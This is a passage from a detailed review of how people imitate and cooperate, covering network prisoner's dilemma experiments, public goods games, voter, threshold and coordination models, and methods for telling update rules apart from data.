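Grujić, Fosco and colleagues proposed a rival account, which they called moody conditional cooperation, in which people respond to how many of their neighbours cooperated and to what they themselves did in the previous round, but ignore who earned more. In the last part of the Madrid experiment, people who had just cooperated were more likely than not to cooperate again if at least three neighbours had also cooperated. Those who had just defected seldom cooperated, and were slightly less likely to do so when more of their neighbours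 had cooperated.

The rule did not describe everyone. In the first part of the experiment, Grujić, Fosco and colleagues classified 125 of the 169 participants as conditional cooperators, while 41 always or mostly defected and three always or mostly cooperated. By the last part, there were 91 conditional cooperators, 69 defectors and nine cooperators. Simulations with this mix of players reproduced both the level of cooperation and the spread of earnings. Simulations in which everyone followed the same average rule came close to the observed level of cooperation but made earnings too equal.

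Stable differences between people could make their choices appear to depend on their own last move, even without anything like a mood. Suppose half of the participants cooperate in 80% of rounds and the other half in 20%, regardless of what happened before. Someone who has just cooperated has an 80% chance of belonging to the first half, so the chance that she cooperates next is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%. For someone who has just defected, it is 32%. Grujić, Fosco and colleagues reduced this problem by removing the most consistent cooperators and defectors before analysing the rest, but smaller differences between people could still produce part of the pattern. Cimini and Sánchez (2014) propose learning as an explanation in *Learning dynamics explains human behaviour in Prisoner's Dilemma on networks*.

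It is also unclear whether conditional cooperators are trying to reward and punish each other. Doing so makes sense when neighbours are fixed. Consistent with this, when neighbours changed every round in Madrid, people who had just cooperated became less likely to cooperate the more cooperation they had seen. But in the data from Traulsen and colleagues, the moody pattern was much the same whether neighbours were fixed or changed every round. Experience may explain the difference, because the Madrid participants had played 47 rounds with fixed neighbours before the changes began, whereas the other experiment used separate groups for the two conditions.

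### Hiding what neighbours earned

The two accounts are hard to tell apart in these experiments because everyone could see both what their neighbours did and how much those neighbours earned. Grujić and Lenaerts (*Do people imitate when making decisions?*, 2020) therefore compared people who could see their neighbours' earnings with people who could not.

The 144 participants, mostly students in Brussels, played 50 rounds on 4 × 4 grids with four fixed neighbours. Two cooperators earned 5 points each and two defectors 1 point each, while a defector who met a cooperator earned 6 and the cooperator nothing. A point was worth 2 euro cents. Participants chose between blue and yellow, so the words "cooperate" and "defect" could not influence them, and they did not know how many rounds there would be. After each round, all of them saw which colours their neighbours had chosen. Eighty participants,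 in five groups, also saw how much each neighbour had earned, while the other 64, in four groups, did not.

In both conditions, cooperation began at about 50%, fell to around 30% within ten rounds and then stayed between 30% and 40%. The distributions of cooperation and earnings across participants did not differ significantly. These aggregate results alone give no evidence that seeing neighbours' earnings had an effect.

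The effect appeared when Grujić and Lenaerts related each decision to switch to the gap between a participant's earnings and those of their neighbours. Their estimates imply roughly these probabilities of switching to the other action:

| Neighbours' earnings compared with one's own | Earnings hidden | Earnings visible |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points lower | 24% | 18% |
| The same | 29% | 29% |
| 10 points higher | 35% | 44% |

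Switching was related to the earnings gap even when participants could not see it. A cooperator among defectors earns less than they do and may stop cooperating only because they defected. The column for hidden earnings therefore shows how strong the relationship is when participants cannot compare payoffs directly. When earnings were visible, the relationship was more than twice as strong on the statistical model's scale. People who fell behind switched more often and people who were ahead switched less often, as they would if they copied success.

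The moody pattern also appeared in both conditions. A participant's own last move changed their estimated probability of cooperating by 35 percentage points, while each additional cooperating neighbour raised it by less than three. Researchers who tested only for this pattern would have found it whether or not participants compared earnings.

Even with random assignment, the statistical evidence is weaker than the tiny reported p-values suggest, because the analysis treats about 7,200 decisions as independent although they came from nine groups whose members kept reacting to each other. A similar analysis found less cooperation when earnings were visible (about 33% compared with 40% halfway through), but the researchers found no such difference when they compared participants' totals.

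Even a reliable difference would not prove that people copied. Grujić and Lenaerts point out that the sight of a richer neighbour might provoke a stronger emotional reaction. Participants on the grid also had only two actions, so anyone who abandoned a disappointing one automatically adopted the other, which looks the same as imitation. In the Bonn market experiment, with five possible outputs, a dissatisfied participant could leave an action without copying the most successful one.

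### An earlier test that found no imitation

Kirchkamp and Nagel (2007) concluded in *Naive learning and cooperation in network experiments* that simple imitation might be negligible. According to Grujić and Lenaerts, Kirchkamp and Nagel found no difference between people who saw what each neighbour had earned and people who saw only the average earnings of the cooperators and defectors around them.

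Comparing participants who see each neighbour's total with participants who see only the average for each action tests whether the form of the information matters. A participant who knows that nearby defectors averaged 16 points and cooperators 9 can copy the more successful action just as easily as one who sees every total, so both groups could have been imitating to the same extent. Hiding neighbours' earnings altogether is a better test of imitation, because participants then lack the information they need to copy success.

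The earlier conclusion did not depend only on this comparison. Kirchkamp and Nagel also estimated a model of how people learned, and in a working paper, *Local and group interaction in prisoners' dilemma experiments*, they attributed behaviour mainly to reinforcement learning. Another version, *Local and Group Interaction in Prisoners` Dilemmas*, reports less cooperation among people arranged in circles than in groups where everyone interacted with everyone else, whereas imitation should have produced more cooperation in the circles. The Brussels experiment shows that earnings influence people who can see them, but people could still learn mostly from their own results.

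### When fixed neighbours do help

One experiment did find that a fixed network sustained cooperation. Rand, Nowak and colleagues (2014), in *Static Network Structure Can Stabilize Human Cooperation*, varied the number of neighbours, *k*, the benefit *b* that a cooperator gives each neighbour and the cost *c* of providing it. Cooperation remained high and stable when

*b*/*c* > *k*,

as evolutionary theory had predicted. It declined when the ratio was lower or when players changed places.

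This could explain some of the failures. In the game used by Traulsen and colleagues, cooperating costs a player 10 cents and gives the other player 30, a ratio of 3, but each player had four neighbours. In the Madrid experiment, the ratio was about 5.7 by the formula Grujić and Lenaerts use, and each player had eight neighbours. Both ratios were below the number of neighbours, so neither experiment met the condition, and neither rules out that a grid would help if cooperation were more valuable.

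The Brussels payoffs did meet this condition. Cooperating cost 1 point and gave each of four neighbours 5, and from the earlier results the researchers expected between 45% and 60% of choices to be cooperative. Only 30% to 40% were, and defectors earned significantly more than cooperators. Grujić and Lenaerts add that an earlier experiment had also met the condition and found little cooperation. The ratio may need to exceed the number of neighbours by a wider margin, or its effect may depend on other features of the experiment.

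### Copying success in public goods games

Researchers also study cooperation with public goods games, in which people decide how much to pay into a common fund. The experimenter multiplies the fund and divides it equally among them. If four people have 20 units each and the experimenter multiplies the fund by 1.6, every unit paid in returns 0.4 to each member, which leaves the contributor 0.6 worse off but the group as a whole 0.6 better off. Each person ends up with 32 units if everyone contributes everything, compared with 20 if nobody contributes.

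A member who keeps all 20 units while the others contribute all of theirs ends up with 44, and the others get 24 each. In any one group, the member who contributes least earns the most. People who copy the top earner will therefore stop contributing.

Burton-Chellew and colleagues (2017), in *Social learning and the demise of costly cooperation in humans*, tested how different kinds of information about others affect people's contributions. Social information never raised contributions and usually lowered them. Contributions were lowest when participants could see how successful people behaved. Participants preferred to copy those people, who had contributed less, rather than follow common behaviour.

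By the final round, the median contribution had fallen below 3 of 20 units in every treatment that gave participants information. It reached zero in five of the eight treatments designed to study social learning. Each of those eight had only 24 participants, so the overall pattern is more reliable than the ranking of any two treatments. Huck, Leutgeb and Oprea (2017) reach a similar conclusion in *Payoff information hampers the evolution of cooperation*.

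Who people compare themselves with could matter here, as it does in Cournot markets. A member of a fully selfish group, earning 20, would have reason to copy the members of a fully cooperative group, who earn 32. But if the cooperative group contains a free-rider who earns 44, copying the highest earner in either group would again spread selfishness. Imitation would then favour cooperation only if people compared the groups' average earnings.

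Contributions can also fall without any copying. People may be willing to contribute if others do, and stop when they see that some do not. Alternatively, many people may misunderstand the game at first and gradually learn from their own payoffs that contributing loses them money. Most experiments show participants both their groupmates' contributions and their own earnings, so a decline is consistent with either explanation. Burton-Chellew and Guérin (2022), in *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation*, separated the two kinds of information in an experiment with 616 participants in Switzerland. They found that learning from one's own payoffs was the more important cause.

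*Expressed disapproval does not sustain long-term cooperation as effectively as costly punishment* (2024) cites a meta-analysis of 237 public goods games by Burton-Chellew and West, which found that people learned to stop contributing sooner when the game made it easier to see that contributing nothing earned them the most. People can learn this by seeing a free-rider succeed, but also by trying a lower contribution themselves.

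### A model with two kinds of learning

If people both copy others and learn from their own results, a model that includes only one of these will be inaccurate. *Interdependence between individual and social learning shapes cooperation with asymmetric exploration* (Hou, She and colleagues, 2025) combines the two. In its model, one randomly chosen player at a time reconsiders her action. She learns from others with some probability and otherwise experiments.

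When a person learns from her neighbours, she gives each one a weight of 1 − ω + ωπ, where π is that neighbour's payoff and ω measures how much payoffs matter. Her probability of cooperating is the cooperating neighbours' share of the total weight. Suppose two neighbours cooperate and earn 6 each, two defect and earn 16 each, and ω = 0.01. Each cooperator has a weight of 1.05 and each defector 1.15, so she cooperates with probability 2.10/4.40, or about 48%. When ω is this small, her choice depends mostly on how many neighbours cooperate and only slightly on their payoffs.

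When a player experiments, she switches to the other action for a trial period and keeps it only if it earns more than her old action did. Suppose that a cooperator gives up 1 for each of her four neighbours, and each neighbour gains 5. A defector with one cooperating neighbour earns 5. If she tries cooperating, her payoff drops to 1, and after a short trial she goes back to defecting. But if a second neighbour has begun to cooperate by the end of a longer trial, she earns 6 and continues. Longer trials favour cooperation because they give neighbours time to copy her.

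The model can explain moody conditional cooperation without assuming that people have moods. Copying makes everyone more likely to cooperate when many neighbours do. Experience strengthens this tendency in cooperators, who see that cooperating has gone well, and weakens it in defectors, who see that defecting has not yet driven their neighbours away from cooperation. Hou and colleagues report from Kirchkamp and Nagel's study that people's own payoffs predict their choices better than their neighbours' payoffs do. The model can also produce this result, because a player uses her own payoffs directly when she experiments but responds mainly to her neighbours' actions when she copies. A weak response to neighbours' payoffs therefore does not prove that people ignore their neighbours.

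Experimenting usually makes cooperation harder to sustain in this model, but it can help cooperation if people experiment less when they are satisfied with their earnings, as in Simon's theory of satisficing. Only cooperating neighbours add to a player's payoff, so satisfied players tend to be in cooperative neighbourhoods, which they leave undisturbed. With long enough trials, cooperation could survive at less than half the usual minimum ratio of benefit to cost.

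Hou and colleagues compared the general patterns in their simulations with earlier experiments and ran no new experiment of their own. They caution that exact comparisons may not be meaningful, because their simulated players reconsider one at a time while participants in experiments all choose at once. They write that cooperators in the experiment by Traulsen and colleagues switched spontaneously more often than defectors, but this evidence is uncertain. The figures were 28% and 25%, and the first comes from only 45 cases, with a margin of error of 7 points. They also contrast that experiment with the successful one by Rand and colleagues as though both had met the condition *b*/*c* > *k*, but the experiment by Traulsen and colleagues did not meet it, since the ratio was 3 and each player had four neighbours. The model shows that two kinds of learning could produce the patterns seen in experiments,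 but it has not yet predicted a new result.

### What people do before they can copy

Copying within the experiments cannot explain why so many people cooperate in the first round, when they have not seen anyone else's choice. About half did so in Brussels, more than half in Madrid and 70% in the groups Traulsen and colleagues studied. People came to the experiments with this habit, which they may have picked up from others in everyday life.

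*Social learning strategies and cooperative behaviour* reports an online experiment in which participants' contributions were more consistent with copying successful people than with conforming or copying prestigious people. There was also some evidence that participants cooperated less when they could see how much their peers had cooperated. But in a simulation based on the results, participants' general tendency to cooperate explained the level of cooperation better than copying did.

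This evidence suggests that copying successful people weakens cooperation more than it sustains it. Copying the majority may instead sustain cooperation where most people already cooperate. *Societal background influences social learning in cooperative decision making* found that British participants tended to cooperate only if enough of their peers did, while Chinese participants were more inclined to copy whichever choice had earned their peers more.

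## Modelling populations of people who imitate

A model of many interacting people has to specify who meets whom, the payoff from each action, and an update rule for how agents change their actions from one round to the next. Changing only the update rule can change the outcome. Suppose 100 diners choose between two equally good restaurants, the Anchor and the Bell, and each wants to eat with as many of the others as possible. At first 60 are at the Anchor, each with 59 others, and 40 are at the Bell, each with 39 others. If they all see everyone and copy a diner with the highest payoff, all 100 are at the Anchor in the next round. If each copies a random person instead, they may take a long time to agree and may end up at the Bell.

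### The voter model

In the voter model, which mathematicians have studied since the 1970s, an agent updates its choice by copying a random neighbour, whatever that neighbour earned. It adopts the neighbour's choice outright, whereas people in DeGroot's model average their opinions.

Suppose that at each step one randomly chosen diner copies another, also chosen at random. The chance that an Anchor diner copies a Bell diner is (60/100) × (40/99), and the chance of the reverse is (40/100) × (60/99). These are equal, so the Anchor is as likely to lose a diner as to gain one, and this is true whatever the split between the restaurants. The expected share at the Anchor therefore stays at 60%. The actual share changes at random until everyone is at the same restaurant, after which nobody has anyone different to copy. Since the expected share is still 60%, the group must end up at the Anchor in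 60% of cases and at the Bell in 40%.

Agreement can take a long time. In this example, each diner updates about 67 times on average before all 100 agree. With 10,000 diners and the same initial shares, the average rises to about 6,700, so a large population stays divided throughout the period most researchers would study.

### Thresholds

People may also wait until enough others have acted. Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, defined a person's threshold as the number or proportion of others who must do something before that person does it too. His main example was a riot, where the risk of arrest falls as more people join in. He assumed people weigh costs and benefits rationally, but a threshold can also come from conformity or learning, so the model does not depend on why people follow each other.

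Suppose 100 people in a square have thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window. That is enough for the person with threshold 1 to join, the two of them are enough for the person with threshold 2, and eventually all 100 riot. If the person with threshold 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the first person would still break a window, but nobody would join a single rioter, so the riot would end there. The average threshold would rise only from 49.5 to 49.51, but the number of rioters would fall from 100 to one.

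In general, let *F*(*x*) be the proportion of people whose threshold is *x* or lower, and *r*(*t*) the proportion rioting in round *t*. Then

*r*(*t* + 1) = *F*[*r*(*t*)],

and the riot stops growing when *F*(*r*) = *r*. Sudden jumps also occur with less artificial thresholds. If they follow a bell curve with a mean of 25, about four people riot when the standard deviation is 12, and practically everyone does when it is 12.5. Granovetter located the jump at about 12.2.

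Chance differences between crowds can therefore greatly affect whether a riot occurs. Suppose each crowd of 100 is a random sample from a city where every threshold from 0 to 99 is equally common. With probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%, the crowd contains nobody with threshold 0 and nobody riots. With probability 14%, it contains exactly one person with threshold 0 but nobody with threshold 1, and there is one rioter. About half of all crowds therefore have at most one rioter, although they all come from the same city. Friendships matter too. When Granovetter simulated the original 100 people but gave friends more influence than strangers, the most common result was a single rioter. He concluded that it is "hazardous to infer individual dispositions from aggregate outcomes".

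Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, found that this extreme sensitivity depends partly on the assumption that people apply their thresholds exactly. In their version, a person with threshold *T* riots with probability

1 / (1 + exp[*m*(*T* − *L*)])

when *L* percent of the group rioted in the last round. With *m* = 0.2, someone whose threshold is 10 points above the current level still joins 12% of the time. In the crowd with nobody at threshold 1, a single rioter would on average lead to about four in the next round, so the gap no longer stops the riot.

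Macy and Evtushenko drew thresholds for groups of 100 from the bell curve at its critical point. With exact thresholds, about a quarter of the groups rioted almost completely and the rest did not. With noisy thresholds, every group reached full participation within about 25 rounds, so making individuals less predictable made the group outcome more predictable. The effect was stronger in groups of 1,000 and much weaker in groups of ten, which have fewer chance actions to bridge gaps between thresholds. Noise had the opposite effect in groups with too few people willing to start. These groups reliably did nothing with exact thresholds, but some rioted with noisy ones. All of this comes from simulations, and neither paper includes measurements of people's actual thresholds.

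### Mixing two kinds of copying

People may copy the best earner on some occasions and whoever is nearby on others. Vilone, Ramasco and colleagues (2012), in *Social and strategic imitation*, modelled such a mixture in a coordination game. Each agent chooses one of two equally good actions and earns 1 for every neighbour who has made the same choice. The simulation then repeats three steps:

1. It picks an agent at random, who plays the game with all her neighbours while they play with theirs.
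2. With probability *q*, she copies a random neighbour, as in the voter model.
3. Otherwise she copies her best-earning neighbour, provided that neighbour earned more than she did.

The result depends on both *q* and the network.

| Who interacts with whom | Only copying the best earner (*q* = 0) | Mixture | Only copying at random (*q* = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbours on a line or grid | Frozen disagreement | Consensus | Consensus, slowly |
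| Everyone with everyone | Consensus at once | Consensus | Long-lasting disagreement |
| Neighbours in a sparse random network | Frozen disagreement | Consensus | Long-lasting disagreement |

People who copy their highest-earning neighbour can stay permanently divided between two choices. Suppose diners are arranged in a line, and each earns 1 for every neighbour who eats at the same restaurant. Everyone on the left eats at the Anchor and everyone on the right at the Bell. The last Anchor diner earns 1, as does her neighbour at the Bell, but her neighbour at the Anchor earns 2, so she stays. The first Bell diner stays for the same reason. If diners sometimes copy at random, the border between the two groups moves back and forth. When there are several borders, they eventually meet and disappear.

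Sparse random networks, where each person has only a few contacts out of thousands, are closer to real social networks than grids are. Vilone and colleagues measured how long it took until fewer than 1% of the links joined people who had chosen differently. Only mixtures of the two rules reached that point, and beyond a certain population size, larger populations took hardly any longer. Each network had one value of *q* that was fastest, but this value differed between networks.

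To explain this, Vilone and colleagues simplify the network to many small groups. Everyone knows all the other members of their own group and has *c* outside contacts for every contact inside it. Let ρᵢ be the share of group *i* at the Anchor and ρ the share in the whole population. Apart from a common factor that only sets the speed, copying at random changes ρᵢ at the rate

[*c* / (1 + *c*)] (ρ − ρᵢ),

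where *c*/(1 + *c*) is the chance that a random contact is an outsider. Copying the best earner changes it at the rate

Θᵢ − ρᵢ,

where Θᵢ is 1 if ρᵢ − ½ + *c*(ρ − ½) is positive and 0 otherwise. In other words, Θᵢ is 1 if most of a member's contacts are at the Anchor, counting both insiders and outsiders. The total change is *q* times the first rate plus 1 − *q* times the second.

Random copying pulls every group towards the population average, so on its own it stops producing change once all groups have the same mixture of choices. Copying the best earner pulls each group towards unanimity, so on its own it stops producing change once each group is unanimous, even if the groups disagree with each other. Only consensus across the whole population meets both conditions, and Vilone and colleagues conclude that combining the two rules must lead there.

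The equations do not quite prove this, because the two pulls can cancel out. If *c* = 1, *q* = 0.5 and 60% of groups favour the Anchor, the equations allow a standstill in which those groups have 87% of their members at the Anchor and the other groups have 20%. Only chance can end the standstill. In a group of ten that favours the Bell, two people are at the Anchor, and the group tips if random copying raises that number to five. A group that favours the Anchor has about nine there and tips only if the number falls to three, which is much less likely. The side with more groups therefore gains, and each group it gains makes the next one easier to tip. With *q* above 0.8, the pull from outside would be enough without chance.

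This also explains why consensus is fastest at an intermediate *q*. When *q* is close to 1, people rarely take the step that turns a local majority into unanimity. The time to consensus is then proportional to 1/(1 − *q*), so it is ten times as long at 0.99 as at 0.9. When *q* is close to 0, groups quickly become unanimous and hardly anyone brings in a different choice.

Vilone and colleagues suggest that people may choose between phone companies or computer brands through a similar process. But they assumed the mixture of these two rules, and they present no evidence that people switch between them or of how often they do.

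### The same songs, different hits

In these models, the same starting point can lead to different outcomes. Researchers can rarely check this outside a simulation, because they usually see only one outcome. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, were able to compare outcomes by running several copies of the same market in parallel.

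The researchers set up a website where 14,341 people, mostly teenagers, could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands, rate them and download the ones they wanted. Some participants saw only the names of the bands and songs. The others also saw how often earlier participants had downloaded each song. The researchers randomly divided the second group into eight "worlds", and people saw only their own world's download counts. Every song began with zero downloads in each world. In one experiment, the songs appeared in random order on a grid. In another, participants who could see the counts got a list with the most popular song at the top.

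In both experiments, all eight worlds had a wider gap between popular and unpopular songs than the group that saw no counts. The worlds also produced different hits. Salganik and colleagues measured this by averaging the differences in each song's share of downloads between pairs of worlds. These differences were larger than those between random halves of the group that saw no counts, so chance variation in taste cannot account for them. Both effects were stronger when the songs were listed in order of popularity.

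Salganik and colleagues measured a song's quality by its popularity among people who saw no counts. They found that the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. *Leading the Herd Astray* reports a further experiment, with 12,207 participants, that inverted the true ranking. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time.

The experiments do not show why people followed the counts. A song that many others have downloaded is more likely to be good, so participants may have been learning, conforming or saving time. The ordered list also made popular songs easier to find.

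Researchers can test a model of imitation by looking at how outcomes vary across populations. Suppose a town has two restaurants, the Anchor and a rival, with one diner at each, and every newcomer goes where a randomly chosen earlier diner went. After 98 newcomers have arrived, every split from 1–99 to 99–1 is equally likely. If newcomers tossed a coin instead, the Anchor's expected share would still be 50%, but it would end up with between 40 and 60 of the 100 diners about 97% of the time, compared with 21% under copying. A 55–45 split in one town therefore cannot refute either rule, but data from twenty towns would easily distinguish them.

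A model of people who copy each other should predict how often each outcome occurs. If the model gives a song a 10% chance of becoming the biggest hit, one success or failure provides almost no evidence about whether the model is right. Researchers need to observe many comparable groups and compare both the average result and the spread of results with the model's predictions.

### What a modeller has to decide

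Agents can copy the best earner only if they can see what others earn. Diners can see that a restaurant is full, but not how much the people inside enjoy their meals. A model that gives agents more information than real people have may produce behaviour that could not occur. The modeller also has to choose whom agents observe, because the same copying rule leads Cournot firms to zero profit if they watch their rivals and to the Nash equilibrium if they watch firms in other markets.

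Agents also need some way of trying actions that nobody near them is using. Theorists often make this very rare in their models, but in the grid experiment by Traulsen and colleagues, participants who were using the same action as all their neighbours switched to a different one about a quarter of the time. Even a little randomness changed the final outcome in the threshold and coordination models, so modellers should base the amount of randomness on data where they can.

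In many models, every agent follows the same rule. Arifovic and Duffy (2018), in *Heterogeneous Agent Modeling*, review laboratory evidence that people follow different rules. In a public goods experiment by Fischbacher and colleagues, 44 participants stated how much they would contribute for each possible average contribution by the others. Half roughly matched the others, about 30% always gave nothing, and 14% matched the others up to a point and then gave less.

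Suppose four people can each contribute up to 20 units. Two are matchers, who begin with 10 and then give whatever the other three gave on average in the previous round. The other two give nothing. The matchers' contributions fall from 10 to 3.3, 1.1 and 0.4, although they follow the same rule throughout. Four matchers would continue to give 10 each. If half of the population are matchers, one group in 16 will consist entirely of them. A model with only one average type would not show this difference between groups.

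Rules may also change with experience, as they did in the 1,200-round markets, so a rule estimated from the first 50 rounds may not describe behaviour in later rounds.

### Copying compared with reinforcement learning

Agents can also learn from their own results instead of copying. Zheng, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm*, compare the two approaches. Many of the models they review use Q-learning, which extends the reward-learning rule that psychologists use. An agent in situation *s* takes action *a*, receives π and finds itself in situation *s*′. It then updates the value of that action:

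*Q*(*s*, *a*) ← (1 − α)*Q*(*s*, *a*) + α[π + γ max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′)].

As before, α is the learning rate. The last term is the value of the best action in the next situation, and γ, between 0 and 1, is the weight on the future. With γ = 0 and only one situation, this reduces to the simpler rule. The agent usually takes the action with the highest value and sometimes experiments.

The two kinds of agent can behave differently in a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose each player gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 1.2 and the cooperator loses 0.2. A cooperator who copies success will defect after meeting a defector, because 1.2 is more than −0.2. Suppose instead that a reinforcement learner faces someone who cooperates until the first defection and never again. With γ = 0.9, continued cooperation is worth 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10 and defection only 1.2, so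 a learner with enough experience will cooperate. With γ = 0, the values are 1 and 1.2, so it will defect. In the simulations that Zheng and colleagues review, cooperation was likewise highest when agents gave a lot of weight to both past experience and the future.

The contrast is even clearer when people want to avoid crowds. Suppose 61 diners are at the Anchor, 40 are at the Bell, and the emptier restaurant is better. If everyone copies the most satisfied diners they can see, all 101 go to the Bell the next evening and find it overcrowded. They then see nobody at the Anchor to copy. Zheng and colleagues describe simulations of a similar problem, in which Q-learning agents were given the number that had gone to a bar the time before. The agents learned to divide themselves almost perfectly. Most settled into fixed habits, while one kept switching, which benefited all the others. This required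 moderate experimentation. With too little, the agents got stuck in a worse arrangement, and with too much, they did worse than if they had tossed coins.

Agents that learn by reinforcement need less information about others, because they do not have to know what anyone else earned. But the modeller must decide what counts as a situation. If agents remember only their own last action, they may know too little to coordinate, while keeping track of every neighbour may take more memory than people have.

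Zheng and colleagues write that imitation accounts for about 62% of people's choices. The figure matches the share of choices that fitted "imitate the best" at the start of the experiment by Traulsen and colleagues. People could have made most of those choices without copying anyone, so the 62% does not measure how much people imitate.

This does not make reinforcement learning the better description. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that it has rarely been tested directly in behavioural experiments and that other learning models may reproduce the same patterns. They regard the two approaches as complementary. Some of the studies they cite combine the two, and often find that a particular mixture produces more cooperation than either rule alone, much as in the coordination game.

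### Payoffs and conformity together

A different mixture combines copying success with following the majority. In the model of Manfredi, Vicario and colleagues (2026), in *Public Goods Game on Complex Networks*, 1,000 agents have four neighbours on average and play public goods games with them. After each round, every agent looks at one random neighbour and copies that neighbour's choice with probability

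*w* × (payoff gap / largest possible gap) + (1 − *w*) × *S*.

The payoff part counts only if the neighbour earned more. *S* is the share of people in the agent's neighbourhood, including the agent, who made the same choice as the neighbour. The weight *w* differs between agents but stays fixed for each one.

A defector with four cooperating neighbours earns more than they do, so with *w* = 1 she never switches. With *w* = 0.5, she copies one of them with probability 0.5 × 4/5, or 40%, in each round. On a ring where everyone has four neighbours, isolated defectors like her prevent full cooperation when there is no conformity. When the game multiplied contributions by 4 or more, even a little conformity led everyone to cooperate.

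The effect of the same rule varied between networks. Average cooperation hardly changed when Manfredi and colleagues rewired 5% of the links on the ring at random. In networks where a few people have very many links, moderate or strong conformity reduced cooperation when contributions were valuable. Without conformity, well-connected cooperators earn a lot and their neighbours copy them, but conformity leads these central people to start following their less connected neighbours.

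In such networks, strong conformity produced average cooperation of about 50%, almost regardless of how valuable contributions were. Every run with conformity ended in complete cooperation or complete defection, so an average of 50% means that about half the runs ended each way, not that half of each population cooperated.

Manfredi and colleagues drew the weights from distributions they had chosen, not from measurements of real people. The model shows that conformity could help or harm cooperation depending on the network, but it does not show how strongly people actually conform.

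### Why aggregate curves cannot identify the rule

A model can match the growth of a habit exactly and still have the wrong update rule. In the earlier example of proportional imitation, diners who see someone from the other restaurant switch to the Bell 27% of the time and to the Anchor 22% of the time. The Bell's share, *p*, therefore grows by 0.05*p*(1 − *p*) per round, which matches the replicator equation.

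Now suppose people ignore payoffs. An Anchor diner who sees a Bell diner switches 5% of the time, and nobody leaves the Bell. The Bell's share again grows by 0.05*p*(1 − *p*), so in a large population it follows the same curve as under proportional imitation. Data on the Bell's share therefore couldn't distinguish the two rules, but data on individuals quickly would, because when the restaurants are equally popular, about 12% of diners switch each round under proportional imitation and about 1% under the other rule.

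The rules also have different practical implications. If the Anchor began to serve better meals than the Bell, proportional imitators would start to return, while people who ignore payoffs would keep moving to the Bell.

Researchers who study culture call this problem equifinality, meaning that different processes or starting points lead to the same result. *Equifinality in empirical studies of cultural transmission* warns that it can arise even in controlled experiments. Deffner, Fedorova and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging theory and data*, give an example with 30 simulated groups linked by migration. They measured how much of the cultural variation lay between groups instead of within them. Conformity keeps groups distinct and migration mixes them, so different combinations of the two gave the same value. Unbiased copying and a preference for rare behaviour gave similarly low values.

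Data collected over time help identify how people learn from one another, but only up to a point. In *Inferring individual-level processes from population-level patterns in cultural evolution*, Kandler, Wilder and Fortunato (2017) simulated people who learned from their parents, their peers, older people or anyone at all. How long the most common behaviour remained so was more informative about the learning process than how varied behaviour was at one moment. But learning from peers and learning from anyone were still almost indistinguishable, and in small populations chance tended to hide conformity. Kandler and colleagues recommend using such data to rule out processes that probably did not produce them, rather than to identify the one that did.

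### Fitting rules to individual choices

To compare rules on individual data, researchers use each rule to assign a probability to every choice a person could make, given what that person had seen. They then check which rule gives the highest probability to the choices people actually made.

Suppose a diner has seen seven people at the Bell and three at the Anchor, and the most satisfied of them was at the Anchor. A conformist with θ = 3 goes to the Bell 93% of the time. Someone who follows the most satisfied diner 90% of the time goes there 10% of the time. If she chooses the Bell, her choice is about nine times as likely under the conformist rule as under the other. But if the most satisfied diner had also been at the Bell, the probabilities would be 93% and 90%, and even ten such choices would barely help to tell the rules apart. Experiments therefore need situations in which the rules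 predict different choices. The comparison should also include people who simply repeat their last choice, because habit can look like copying.

Multiplying the probabilities that a rule assigns to all the observed choices gives the likelihood of the data under that rule. Researchers adjust parameters such as θ to maximise this likelihood. A rule with more parameters can fit better just because it is more flexible, so researchers compare rules fairly by penalising extra parameters or by testing the rules on choices not used to fit them.

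Deffner and colleagues recommend checking the method on artificial data before using it on real data. A researcher can simulate participants with θ = 2, fit the model and see whether the estimate is close to 2. If it is not, the experiment is too small or its situations are too similar. The researcher can also simulate many datasets under each rule and record how often the method picks each rule in a table called a confusion matrix. If the method mistakes payoff copiers for conformists in 40 datasets out of 100, then finding that conformity fits the real data best is only weak evidence that the participants conformed.

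Deffner and colleagues demonstrated this with data from 30 simulated years, covering individuals, their contacts and the behaviour of both. Few real studies have records this detailed. Because the researchers generated the data themselves, they could compare the estimated rates of conformity, innovation and migration with the true ones.

A rule that fits individual choices may not reproduce how a group behaves, and the "trial and error" rule did not do so for the four-firm markets. Small errors can build up as people react to each other. *Modeling Human Behavior in a Strategic Network Game with Complex Group Dynamics* (2025) describes a test for this problem. The researchers fitted several kinds of agent to human play in a game where people give tokens to each other, take them or keep them. They then compared whole societies of these agents with 15 human games left out of the fitting. For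 each game, they ran four simulations with the same starting positions and the same number of players and rounds. They also included agents that acted at random but gave, took and kept tokens as often as people did, to see how much of the match required a rule.

Simulating an experiment with a different design from the one used to set a model's parameters is a stricter test of the model. Arifovic and Duffy describe a model by Arifovic and Ledyard in which people differ in how much they care about others and gradually learn which contributions work well for them. Arifovic and Ledyard chose its parameters using one set of public goods experiments and then, without changing them, simulated another researcher's experiment with a different group size and return on contributions. The model also reproduced the puzzling rise in contributions that occurs when experimenters announce that the game is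 restarting.
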